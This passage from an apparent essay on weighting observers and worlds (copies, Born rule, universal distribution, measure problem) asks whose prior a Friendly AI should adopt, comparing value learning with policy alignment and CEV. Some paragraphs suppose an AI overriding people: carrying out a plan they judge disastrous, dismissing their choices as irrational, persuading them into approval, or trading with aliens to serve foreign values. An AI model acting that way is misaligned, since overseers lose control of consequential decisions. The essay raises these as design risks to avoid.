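The simplest rule gives every observer a weight of 1, so the weight of a group is the number of observers in it. Exact copies complicate this rule. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in the same state have two experiences or one. He called the first view "Duplication" and the second "Unification".

The printout bet depends on the answer. If 100 agents differ only in what their printouts show, then under Unification there is exactly one experience of seeing a 0 and one of seeing a 1, whatever X is, so an agent that weighed experiences would have no more reason to guess 0 than 1.

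Bostrom defended Duplication mainly by pointing out what Unification implies in an infinite universe. Random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, and under Unification each possible experience would occur exactly once. Nobody could then add to the pain in the universe by hurting someone, or to the happiness by helping. Instruments would also become useless. In a large world, a reading is evidence because observers get it more often when it is correct, but every reading would be equally common whatever the truth was.

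Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined exchanging matching parts of two identical brains, one piece at a time, until all the matter had changed places. If you are one of these brains, you don't move at any point, yet you end up on the other side of the operating table. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience, exist throughout the operation.

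Bostrom then asked when one mind becomes two. He assumed that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagined one built from copper wire. An engineer draws an imaginary plane along the middle of every wire, slides a sheet of insulation into the plane, and then pulls the halves apart. Given Duplication, there is one mind at the start and two at the end. An imaginary plane can't create a mind, and neither can moving apart two halves that already work independently, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. Before that, current could get around a blockage in the upper half by crossing into the lower half. Afterward, each half would respond only to its own inputs. So on his account, a computer with thick wires holds only one observer until someone insulates the halves from each other.

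If the insulation covers only part of the circuit, only part of the experience exists twice. If it covers the whole circuit but lets signals through at random, Bostrom thought there could be a fractional number of identical experiences, such as 1.78. The same can happen in a single computer with unreliable components. If the components all happen to respond correctly during one run, the computer might produce 0.85 of a mind, which would feel just like a whole one. Bostrom said there is less experience in this case in the same sense that there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two.

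A measure-based reasoner can accept fractions, since weights needn't be whole numbers. A more serious concern is that Bostrom's criterion makes a lot of value depend on details that don't affect what the computer does. Engineers sometimes protect a computer from faults by running the same program on three processors and comparing the results. There is one mind if the processors combine their results after every elementary operation, but there are probably three if they run separately for an hour. An operator could therefore triple the welfare of a contented AI by checking for errors less often.

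Counting copies fails when there are infinitely many of them, because the group that sees a 0 and the group that sees a 1 are both infinite.

### Squared amplitudes

The Born rule weights each branch by its squared amplitude, regardless of how many observers it contains. Deutsch and Wallace's argument that a rational agent must use these weights depends on the premise that dividing a branch into equal pieces doesn't change its value. Someone who gives every branch the same weight will reject this premise, because dividing a branch produces more branches to count.

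Counting branches leads to strange results, however. Suppose a measurement gives "up" with a squared amplitude of 0.9 and "down" with 0.1. An agent that counts branches assigns each result a weight of 1/2. Now suppose that, if the result is "up", someone will roll a quantum die that has nothing to do with the bet. There will be six "up" branches and one "down" branch, so the weight of "up" rises to 6/7. If they roll the die only after "down", it falls to 1/7. The agent would have to change its bet on the particle because of a later die roll. In practice, stray light and air molecules split branches all the time, so there isn't even a definite number of branches to count.

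Weights proportional to amplitude rather than its square have a similar problem. In this example, the amplitudes are about 0.95 for "up" and 0.32 for "down", so "up" would get 75% of the weight. Rolling the die after "up" produces six branches with amplitudes of about 0.39 each, which add up to 2.32 and raise the share of "up" to 88%. Squaring avoids this because each of the six branches has a weight of 0.15, so their total is still 0.9.

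This is a good reason to prefer squares, but it doesn't prove that splitting has no value. An altruist who accepts Duplication thinks that insulating a computer's wires creates another mind whose happiness counts in full. If a quantum die leaves six people where there was one, the altruist needs a reason not to count them the same way. Deutsch and Wallace's premise rules out counting them that way, but someone who disagrees about the value of copies need not accept it.

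### Many copies in one branch

The Born rule also doesn't specify how to weight copies within a single branch. Page (2009) argued in *The Born Rule Dies* that the rule can't give observers the probabilities they need in a large universe.

He used a toy universe with two regions, each containing an observer who sees either a 1 or a 2. In quantum theory, a mathematical object called a projection operator represents a yes-or-no question, and the Born rule gives the probability of "yes". In a single laboratory, exactly one of the questions "Does the observer see a 1?" and "Does the observer see a 2?" has the answer "yes", so the two probabilities of "yes" add up to 1. With two regions, "Does someone see a 1?" and "Does someone see a 2?" can both have the answer "yes", so the two probabilities can add up to 2.

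Page proved that no other pair of mutually exclusive questions solves the problem. If both observers see a 1, the probability of seeing a 1 should be 1, and if both see a 2, it should be 0. If one sees a 1 and the other sees a 2, it should be 1/2. This can happen in two ways, because the observer who sees the 1 can be in either region. A quantum state can combine these two arrangements in any proportion, and the probability should still be 1/2. But any yes-or-no question that distinguishes between the combinations is certain to get a yes for one of them, which gives a probability of 1 instead of 1/2. A question that doesn't distinguish between them gives the same probability for all of them, either 0 or 1.

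The Born rule still works for someone who can see the whole universe. Page, borrowing Tegmark's terms, called such an observer a "bird" and one who sees only its surroundings a "frog". Frogs need an additional rule, and the quantum state doesn't determine which one.

Suppose the state combines two universes with equal squared amplitudes. The small one has 10 laboratories, 9 of which read 0, and the large one has 1,000 laboratories, 200 of which read 0. If we average the proportions in the two universes, the probability of reading 0 is 0.55. If we count laboratories across both universes, it is 209/1,010, or about 0.21. If every reading that occurs anywhere is equally likely, it is 0.5. Page rejected rules that make every existing observation equally likely, because almost every possible observation has some amplitude, so our orderly observations would be an extraordinary coincidence under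 such a rule. He proposed a rule that averages over volume, but his argument doesn't depend on that proposal.

Because the measure-based reasoner doesn't ask which observer it is, it needs this additional rule less than the Bayesian reasoner does. If value is proportional to the number of people affected, the measure-based reasoner can multiply the squared amplitude of each universe by the number of people its choice affects there. This works as long as both numbers are finite.

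### Cutting off an infinite universe

Suppose infinitely many laboratories read 0 and infinitely many read 1. The share that read 0 depends on the order in which we count them, as with the even numbers in Tegmark's example. If we list the laboratories in groups of 100, with 99 zeros followed by a 1, the share is 99%. If we alternate zeros and ones, the share is 50%, even though both lists include every laboratory exactly once.

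Cosmologists get a definite proportion by choosing a cut-off. They count everything inside a finite region, let the region grow, and see whether the proportion settles. In evenly filled space, the natural choice is a growing sphere. If 1% of computers fail in every region, the proportion that work will settle at 99% wherever the sphere is centred.

Eternal inflation provides no such natural choice. Suppose the number of new bubbles doubles every billion years. Each bubble produces an early civilisation when it is one billion years old and a late civilisation when it is ten billion years old. If we go through the bubbles one at a time, we count one early civilisation for every late one. But if we count everything that has happened up to some date, we find about 512 early civilisations for every late one, however late the date, because most bubbles are always too young to have produced a late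 civilisation. An altruistic AI might have to choose between a policy that helps each early civilisation and one that helps each late civilisation 100 times as much. It would help the late civilisations if it counted by bubble and the early ones if it counted by date.

The physics alone doesn't determine which method is right. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and Page concluded that the solution must include rules logically independent of the universe's quantum state.

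Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and have someone's exact memories, make the choice of cut-off even more important. If the universe lasts forever after the stars burn out, random fluctuations will produce infinitely many of them in a region that has had only finitely many ordinary brains. A cut-off at 100 billion years almost certainly includes none of them, but with a late enough cut-off they are the overwhelming majority.

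A Boltzmann brain usually dissolves before it can do anything, so its choices have no effect. Both of Dai's agents can therefore ignore Boltzmann brains when they compare actions, even if they can't rule out being one. But an agent that wants to raise the average quality of experience in the universe can't ignore them, because improving the lives of ordinary people would have almost no effect on the average.

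### The universal distribution

Another way to keep the total weight of infinitely many observers finite is to give most of them very little weight. The universal distribution, based on work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, assigns weights according to the length of computer programs. Finney used it in *Summary of UDASSA* to describe a view he developed partly from Dai's ideas. UDASSA combines the "universal distribution" with the "absolute self-selection assumption", that you should think of your present moment of experience as a random sample from all such moments.

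The distribution needs a universal machine, which is a simple computer that can run any program. Imagine choosing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The weight of a pattern *x* is the chance that the machine outputs *x*:

w(x) = Σ (1/2)^L(p) ≈ (1/2)^K(x)

The sum covers every program *p* that outputs *x*, where L(p) is the length of *p* in bits and K(x) is the length of the shortest such program. The shortest programs contribute most of the weight. If the shortest program for one pattern is 20 bits longer than the shortest program for another, the first pattern has 1/2²⁰, or 1/1,048,576, of the second's weight.

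Finney thought that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. One part generates a universe, and the other finds the observer in it. If the parts take U and L bits, the observer's weight is roughly (1/2)^(U + L). An observer in a simple universe can have a low weight if it is hard to find. Finney expected the two parts together to be much shorter than a program that describes a particular brain directly.

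The rule gives familiar results in simple cases. Two copies that are equally easy to find have programs of equal length, so together they have twice the weight of one. A fair quantum coin adds one bit to the description of an observer's location whether it lands heads or tails, so both outcomes get the same weight. The Born rule becomes part of the method for finding observers. We learn it from experience, like any other law of physics, because a program that selects branches by squared amplitude fits our observations far better than one that uses unsquared amplitudes.

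The rule can also handle infinitely many observers. Suppose they live at places numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the program specifies a place by writing its number in binary, preceded by enough zeros to show how long the number is.

| Place | Bits needed | Weight of each place | Weight of the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
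| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The rows continue forever, but their weights add up to 1.

Boltzmann brains lose most of their weight for the same reason. A particular one might appear only after an extremely long time, and specifying when takes a huge number of bits. But a shorter program could find an ordinary brain and then search for the first random fluctuation that matches it. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, that Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight. This is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but much larger than the weight it would get from specifying the time directly.

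The drawback is that identical people count unequally. In the table's scheme, someone at place 1 has about 275 billion times the weight of an identical person at place 1,000,000. This could affect the printout bet. Suppose there are 100 numbered laboratories, and the agent knows which one has the faulty printer but not which one the agent is in. If the fault is in laboratory 1, it has about half of the total weight, so seeing a 0 is almost no evidence about X. If the fault is in laboratory 100, it has about 1/8,000 of the weight, so the printout is nearly conclusive. A laboratory's number doesn't seem like a good reason for this difference.

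The universal distribution also gives a different answer from Bostrom's about thick computers. In a computer two atoms thick, a program can find the same mind in either layer, so the mind has twice the weight it would have in a computer one atom thick. Separating the layers doesn't change that weight, which avoids Bostrom's sudden jump from one mind to two. But it also implies that moving someone from the thicker computer to the thinner one is as bad as a 50% chance of shutting them down. This implication may not hold, because it depends on how the program finds the mind. A program that found the computer once and then followed it while it lost a layer would need hardly any extra bits, so the mind would keep nearly all of its weight.

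It is hard to know what the universal distribution implies in general, because nobody can list the shortest programs that produce someone's experiences. Those programs might not have Finney's two parts. A program might save space by using its description of the laws of physics to specify a location too, which would give a huge weight to whoever lived there.

If the weights for infinitely many observers add up to 1, they have to favour some observers over others. At most 100 observers can have a weight of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a millionth or more. But the weights don't have to depend on program length, let alone halve with every extra bit. Someone could instead rank universes by how dramatic their histories are and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which also add up to 1.

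### Which machine?

Dai helped develop this approach but later turned against it. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objected that there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own universal distribution, and that nothing makes one of them uniquely suitable.

Choosing a machine is like choosing a programming language. Suppose an observer has seen ten zeros and wants to predict the next digit. In most languages, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a single instruction, and the shorter program would then print a 1 next.

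*Summary of UDASSA* treats the choice of machine as fairly harmless, because the weights from any two machines differ by at most a constant factor. A program for one machine can run on another with a translator, which adds a fixed number of bits. But the constant can be very large. A translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million, and a realistic one might need thousands of bits.

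Defenders of Solomonoff's approach to prediction reply that the differences disappear as evidence accumulates: after enough digits, observers who started with different machines will almost certainly make nearly the same predictions. This is less useful for an altruist comparing distant parts of a multiverse than for someone predicting digits. If two universes contain the same observations, no evidence will ever change their relative weights. Two AIs that used different machines could agree about every experiment, but one could forever care a million times as much about universe A as about universe B, while the other cared a million times as much about B.

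The reply also conflicts with the standard answer to the objection that the universal distribution can't be computed. No program can calculate the distribution exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right output. Defenders say that a real reasoner can use a computable approximation. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable method of assigning probabilities to sequences fails on some sequence with a simple rule behind it. A program can generate such a sequence by calculating, at each step, which digit the method gives the lower probability and making that the next digit. The method never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero.

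Different approximations can rule out different sequences, and two reasoners who use them may never agree, however much evidence they share. Guaranteeing eventual agreement requires a distribution that can't be computed. An AI has to use a computable one, so its designers can't assume that their choice of machine will eventually stop mattering.

Dai also objected that computation is only a small part of mathematics. The universal distribution gives no weight to structures that no program can generate, and he didn't see how anyone could be sure that these don't exist. He tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, but then he had to choose a version of set theory, and some conceivable things still had no description. His example was a device that can determine whether any statement of set theory is true.

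His practical worry was that someone would build the universal distribution into an AI, which would then be unable to believe in anything uncomputable "no matter what evidence it might observe". Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, found this puzzling because even a simple formal system for arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. But an AI could prove theorems about uncomputable functions without taking seriously the possibility that physics contains one. An AI that considers only universes a program can generate will have to attribute every apparent exception to some longer program.

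Dai returned to his earlier proposal that the weights express how much an agent cares about outcomes. An agent that accepts this doesn't have to discover the correct machine, but it still has to choose weights.

### Counting each computation once

Under the universal distribution, an observer's weight depends on how hard that observer is to find. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a theory in which the agent instead reasons about which computations the universe runs. The agent locates itself by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's program on.

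The agent's hypotheses cover both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and determines which facts about computations the physical world makes real. This doesn't work with ordinary probabilities, because an agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 would always conclude that the universe is calculating 2 + 2. The theory therefore leaves the agent uncertain about what programs output, and represents this uncertainty with a set of probability-like distributions instead of one.

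The agent's values depend on which computations occur. In an example from the discussion of the theory, an agent cares only about whether it sees a red room and whether it sees a green room. The location of the copy that sees a room doesn't matter, and a thousand copies in identical red rooms count the same as one. The theory therefore needs no copy counts, wire thicknesses or cut-offs.

Counting each experience once resembles Bostrom's Unification and seems to have similar drawbacks. If the universe is so large that it contains every possible experience, it is hard to see how an agent could improve anything. In the printout case, some copy sees a 0 whatever X is, so an agent that counted this way might bet like someone who cares only whether anybody wins, and accept only if the possible loss was smaller than the gain.

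The authors' main concern is the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. For the agent that might see a red or a green room, no outcome can be worse than seeing neither room or better than seeing both. More generally, nothing can be worse than the destruction of the universe, and creating an extra world can never do harm overall, even if it is full of suffering. Most people would disagree. Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. Unless this problem is solved, an AI that followed the principle would have no reason to avoid creating miserable minds, which seems disqualifying for a Friendly AI.

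### Infinite totals

Altruists who do count every person have a different problem in an infinite universe. If there are already infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, helping someone leaves both totals infinite. Comparing proportions isn't reliable either. Suppose every house in an infinite city has three happy residents and one unhappy one. The residents could move so that every house had one happy resident and three unhappy ones, without anyone's mood changing.

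Weights that add up to 1 keep the total value finite if there is a limit to how good or bad a life can be. If every life has a value between −1 and 1, the weighted total is also between −1 and 1. Helping someone raises the total by the improvement in their life multiplied by their weight, so the agent can compare any two actions.

Without the limit, the weighted total can still be infinite. The rows in the table of places have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If lives in those rows are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, each of the infinitely many rows adds 1 to the total. An altruist also has to accept that location matters morally. Moving a happy person from place 4 to place 1 makes their happiness count 16 times as much, so an agent might spend resources on moving people instead of helping them.

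A growing sphere treats everyone equally, but one person's happiness makes no difference to the average over an infinite population. An agent that considers only what it does in its own laboratory will therefore conclude that all its actions are equally good. The measure-based reasoner does better because its choice also determines what its copies do. If its copies occur throughout space with some average density, however low, and each helps one person, the average rises slightly. The density is the same whatever the agent chooses, so it can tell which action is best without knowing how rare its copies are. This depends on the average converging as the sphere grows, which is plausible in evenly filled space but not in eternal inflation, where the answer changes with the cut-off.

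## Whose weights the AI should use

Under the usual plan for a Friendly AI, the AI learns from people which outcomes are good and uses its own knowledge to predict which actions will produce them. This makes sense if the AI knows more about the world than the people it serves. But the AI also needs weights on worlds, and neither physics nor the theory of computation supplies a set that everyone must accept. If the weights measure how real each world is, they are facts the AI should work out for itself. But if they measure how much people care about each world, they are part of people's values, and an AI that learns people's utilities but uses its own prior has the wrong values.

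### Two worlds and two projects

Suppose worlds A and B both exist, and an AI runs in both without being able to tell which one it is in. It can carry out one of two projects. The A project produces 1 unit of benefit in A and nothing in B. The B project produces 5 units in B and nothing in A. The people the AI serves give A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, so for them the projects are worth:

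A project: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

B project: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

They prefer the A project. An AI that has learned their utilities perfectly but weights the worlds equally gets 0.5 for the A project and 2.5 for the B project, so it chooses the B project. The A project is better only if A has more than 5/6 of the weight.

No observation can settle this disagreement. The AI and the people agree that both worlds exist, and they agree about what each project would do and how good the results would be. If the AI discovered which world it was in, it could carry out the A project in A and the B project in B, and everyone would be satisfied. But the discovery wouldn't show that either set of weights was wrong.

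Preferring the A project is different from making an ordinary mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him, and he will ask for box B as soon as he knows where the diamond is. The people who prefer the A project already know everything that happens in both worlds, so they have no such reason to change their minds. The only thing that might change their minds is the further fact about measure that Finney believed in and Dai doubted.

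The AI can't reliably find people's weights by watching what they choose, since exchanging probability for utility leaves every choice the same. If the AI assumes that equal weights are correct and that a unit of benefit is worth the same everywhere, people who choose the A project will seem to be making a mistake, and an AI designed to allow for human irrationality may disregard their choice. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a similar problem that arises even in a single world. Behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they plan, and many combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

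### Value learning and policy alignment

Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, compared two designs. An AI that uses value learning finds out people's utility function and maximises it according to the AI's own beliefs. An AI that uses policy alignment, a name Dai suggested, does what people would want it to do according to their own beliefs and utilities. If *e* is the AI's evidence, *a* is an action and *w* is a world, the two designs maximise these sums:

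Value learning: Σ P_AI(w | e, a) × U(w)

Policy alignment: Σ P_people(w | the AI does a when it sees e) × U(w)

Under policy alignment, the AI chooses the A project in the two-project example. It doesn't need to separate people's weights from their utilities, because only the products of the two affect its choice.

The design is closely related to updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent avoids conflicts with its later selves by judging every action from a fixed prior. Demski proposed avoiding conflicts between people and an AI in a similar way, by judging the AI's actions from the people's prior.

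The AI can still use information that the people don't have. In the printout case, suppose they have no idea what the digit X is but know that the computer is right 99% of the time. They would want the AI to guess whatever the printout shows, so an AI that sees a 0 guesses 0.

A reader of *Policy Alignment* objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if it can't explain how it knows. Demski replied that people who trust the AI's lottery predictions will want it to buy the ticket, and people who have good reason to distrust them won't. If the ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, people should approve of buying it as long as they think the AI's claim to know the numbers has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being correct. But if a plan does 1 unit of good when the AI is right and 9 units of harm when it is wrong, they have to be more than 90%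 confident that the AI is right.

Policy alignment therefore lets the AI act on its superior knowledge only as far as people trust it. This matters most in an emergency. Demski imagined one in which the AI considers a plan excellent, people consider it disastrous, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value-learning AI would carry out the plan, while a policy-aligned AI would not. He acknowledged that a value-learning AI might set up safeguards against this situation, because people want to be involved in big decisions about their future.

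The drawback of policy alignment is that people may trust the AI too little. Suppose a treatment does 1 unit of good if the AI's diagnosis is right and 2 units of harm if it is wrong. People think the AI is right 60% of the time, so they value treatment at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and don't want it. If the AI is actually right 99% of the time, treatment is worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, and a policy-aligned AI would withhold a very useful treatment. Given enough time, people would probably want to test the AI on old cases first, which would correct this error, but testing can't correct a bad prior over universes that nobody will ever observe.

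Policy alignment also has to deal with irrationality. People's beliefs are often inconsistent, so the AI still has to decide which ones to take seriously, just as a value-learning AI has to do with their desires. The reader who raised the lottery objection also worried about persuasion, because an AI that can explain a plan until people approve of it can change the beliefs its plan is judged by. Judging the explanation by people's present beliefs would help, but they may think a surprising answer is unlikely to be true and so not want the AI to tell them. The AI would have to ask whether they approve of a general policy of reporting what a trustworthy method finds.

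### Whether the AI should know more than the people

Demski also gave examples where the AI's prior contains more or less information than people have. In one, an AI starts with a million digits of pi in memory, and the people it serves know at most a hundred. Omega, the perfect predictor from the counterfactual mugging problem, asks the AI for money because of a digit that the AI knows and the people don't. The AI refuses, but people who accept the argument for paying would want it to pay. A reader thought the AI should refuse because it knew the money would be lost. Demski conceded that the example wouldn't persuade anyone who rejects paying in general.

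He therefore offered another example, in which Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take only half of what is inside, and $10 otherwise. An AI that begins with a proof of what Omega does will treat the amount as settled, take everything and get $10. People who don't have the proof would expect more money from a policy of taking half, which would earn $500. The reader replied that a value-learning AI could also get the $500 if its prior didn't include the proof. This seems right, but the designer then has to decide how much of its knowledge the AI should ignore, and people's own prior is one possible standard.

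At the other extreme, an AI might begin with the universal distribution and no information about our world. It could then give a simpler universe much more weight than ours. Suppose powerful beings there offer to serve human values in their universe if the AI serves alien values in ours. An AI that gives their universe a weight of 0.9 and ours 0.1 would accept, because it expects to gain 0.9 and lose 0.1. People with the opposite weights would expect to lose 0.9 and gain only 0.1. Demski didn't think this bargain was likely, but found it plausible that some strange universe would have more weight than ours and make a similar offer.

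Dai commented on *Policy Alignment* that the discussion had left out the most important consideration. If probabilities measure how much existence each world has, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want the AI to learn his prior and use it. But he was very unsure what his prior should be, and would gladly change it if someone solved the relevant philosophical problems, so he doubted that it contained anything the AI should adopt uncritically.

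Demski answered that a person who knows they are confused will want their actions to depend on philosophical arguments that haven't been found yet. A policy-aligned AI would take this into account and might use a lot of computing power to look for those arguments. But he accepted the proposal only as far as he accepted UDT, "which is not entirely", and wasn't sure that anyone's present prior was worth making permanent.

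Dai's distinction suggests a compromise in which the AI supplies the facts and people supply the weights on worlds. Suppose the A project works only if a conjecture is true. The AI has a proof, but people give the conjecture even odds and don't trust the AI's mathematics. By their beliefs and weights, the A project is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, slightly less than the B project's 0.5. A value-learning AI that weights the worlds equally also prefers the B project, by 2.5 to 0.5. An AI that combines its own mathematics with people's weights values the A project at 0.9 and chooses it. If weights are degrees of concern, the people would make the same choice if they understood the proof.

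The compromise requires a boundary between facts and concern, though, and people's choices don't reveal where it is. The AI would have to ask them, and most people have never considered how much they care about other universes. One of Demski's readers proposed a more practical approach, in which the AI would normally rely on its own beliefs but ask for clarification whenever its choice differed too much from what policy alignment recommended. In the two-project example, it would ask before starting the B project.

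### Combining people whose weights differ

The people the AI asks may disagree about the weights. Suppose Ann gives A a weight of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. If only one of the worlds is real and these are credences about which one, evidence can bring their credences closer. After an observation that is 1,000 times as likely in A as in B, Ann is 99.99% sure of A and Bob is 99.1% sure. If both worlds exist and the weights are degrees of concern, Ann and Bob learn from the same observation only which world they are probably in, and they can go on disagreeing forever about how much each world matters.

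In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to show how the AI should combine people's preferences. If everyone, including the AI, maximises expected utility using the same probabilities, and the AI is indifferent between two options whenever every person is, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applied this to a Friendly AI and concluded that any other rule could lead to choices that are bad for everyone. For example, an AI that values equality for its own sake might give two people 1 unit of utility each instead of tossing a coin and giving the winner 3. Both people would prefer the coin toss, because their expected utility would be 1.5. The theorem doesn't determine how much each person's utility should count.

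It also fails when people have different priors. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, so both want to fight. With the average of their beliefs, each has an even chance of winning and expects −2. An AI that has a single set of probabilities and values the men equally will want to stop the duel, although both men prefer to fight.

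Gilboa and colleagues thought the AI's position (society's, in their case) was reasonable, because the men agree only by holding contradictory beliefs. They required the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They proved that the group's utilities and probabilities must then each be a weighted combination of its members'. If Ann and Bob count equally, each world gets a weight of 0.5, and the AI carries out the B project.

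Ann and Bob may not have exact weights for worlds they have barely thought about. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extended this kind of averaging to people who each have a set of priors. In one of its results, the group's set must include some weighted average of every combination of its members' priors. Suppose Ann's weight for A is anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95 and Bob's is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. If Ann and Bob count equally, the averages run from 0.45 to 0.625. These are all below 0.83, so the B project is still better.

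In the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, the post's author doubted that people's different beliefs were a problem for a Friendly AI, since it could estimate probabilities better than anyone. A reader replied that this probably depends on what priors are. If they are beliefs about facts, the AI can use its own estimates, and Harsanyi's theorem applies again. If they are degrees of concern, the AI has no better estimate to replace them with.

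### Bets, trades and bargains

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) proposed leaving everyone's prior as it is. In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

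A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do this. If Alice's share of the sum is *r*, the robot gives her the whole cake only when 30r is at least 20, or *r* is at least 2/3, and gives Bob the whole cake only when *r* is at most 1/3, so no fixed *r* allows both. The robot has to change their shares according to how well each of them predicted what it sees. Starting from equal shares, a red cake multiplies Alice's by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she then counts nine times as much as he does. The calculation is the same as Bayes's rule, but it changes how much the robot favours each person.

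Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, hoped that arrangements like this would encourage rival countries to share an AI instead of racing to build their own, since each would expect to benefit from its own predictions. But after ten independent observations like the red cake, Alice would count about 3.5 billion times as much as Bob. It seems harsh for an AI to stop caring about a country because its experts made bad forecasts.

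If the numbers measure how much people care about each world, nobody has made a bad forecast. If the cake is red in one world and green in another, Alice and Bob exist in both, and Alice cares mainly about the red-cake world and Bob about the other, then giving Alice the red cake and Bob the green one is a trade that gives each of them cake where they value it most. This is easier to defend than the duel, where at least one man is overconfident. However, the Bob in the red-cake world gets no cake, and he may care much more about his own world once he is in it. Updateless and updating agents disagree about whether the agreement still binds him.

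People also won't agree to share an AI if they could do better without it. In the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, a reader imagined one agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another that wants to fill it with staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. Both would rather toss a coin for the universe, which gives each a 50% chance, but neither would accept certain defeat. Yet no expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The two agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner. The reader found this unsatisfying because the AI wouldn't represent what the agents had jointly wanted.

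The two-project example assumed that the AI serves people who favour A. If B also has inhabitants, they may give B a weight of 0.9, and they have at least as strong an interest in the B project as anyone in A. An AI that consulted only the people in A would let them decide how much the people in B count. Averaging equally over both populations gives each world a weight of 0.5. But if B has more inhabitants, someone has to decide whether to average over people or over worlds, which again requires choosing weights.

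### What people would want on reflection

In the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai wrote that on the concern view, choosing the initial weights was a task for moral philosophy. A designer who doesn't trust present-day philosophers could ask the AI to work out what people would conclude after much more thought. Yudkowsky proposed something like this in 2004 as the aim of a Friendly AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

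Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need more agreement to steer humanity toward a specific future than to prevent a disaster. If the predictions varied too much, a young AI was supposed to leave the problem unsolved and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely. He intended the procedure as a starting point that could be rewritten or abolished if humanity was predicted to want that, and admitted he might abandon the whole idea within a year.

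This would handle some of the possible answers to Dai's question well. If measure is a fact that people could eventually discover, predicting what they would think if they knew more should reveal it, just as it reveals where Fred's diamond is. If measure is instead how much people care about each world, and everyone's weights would converge, the AI could use the weights they converge on. If the weights would stay far apart, the AI could wait and avoid irreversible choices between worlds.

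But the prediction itself needs a prior. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," Yudkowsky wrote, and he accepted that the programmers' choice of starting point could have a huge effect on humanity's future. He expected that versions of Fred in different quantum branches would learn different things and probably design different AIs. To combine their conclusions, the AI would have to decide how much each version counts, which is what it was supposed to learn from Fred.

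How much this matters depends on how reflection works. Suppose people who reflect in A would end up giving A a weight of 0.9, and people who reflect in B would give it 0.2. An AI that starts with a weight of *w* on A and averages these conclusions gets

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)

If *w* is 0.9, the result is 0.83. Using 0.83 as the new starting weight gives about 0.78, and further repetitions bring it steadily closer to 2/3. This happens whatever weight the AI starts with, so a poor first choice does no lasting harm. But if the people in each world would come to care only about their own world, the average is *w*, so reflection leaves any starting weight unchanged, including a poor one.

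Yudkowsky thought there might be several self-consistent results, and was willing to accept any that gave humanity a good place to live. This is reasonable if the results differ only in the details of a good future, but harder to accept if they differ in how much the inhabitants of B matter, because the AI could start with almost no weight on B and then discount the objections of everyone who lives there.

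## What can go wrong in the design

An AI that waits for people to agree on weights must be able to adopt their conclusion. Some designs would prevent this, and others would give the AI misleading predictions or a reason to fill its computers with copies of itself.

### A prior that evidence cannot correct

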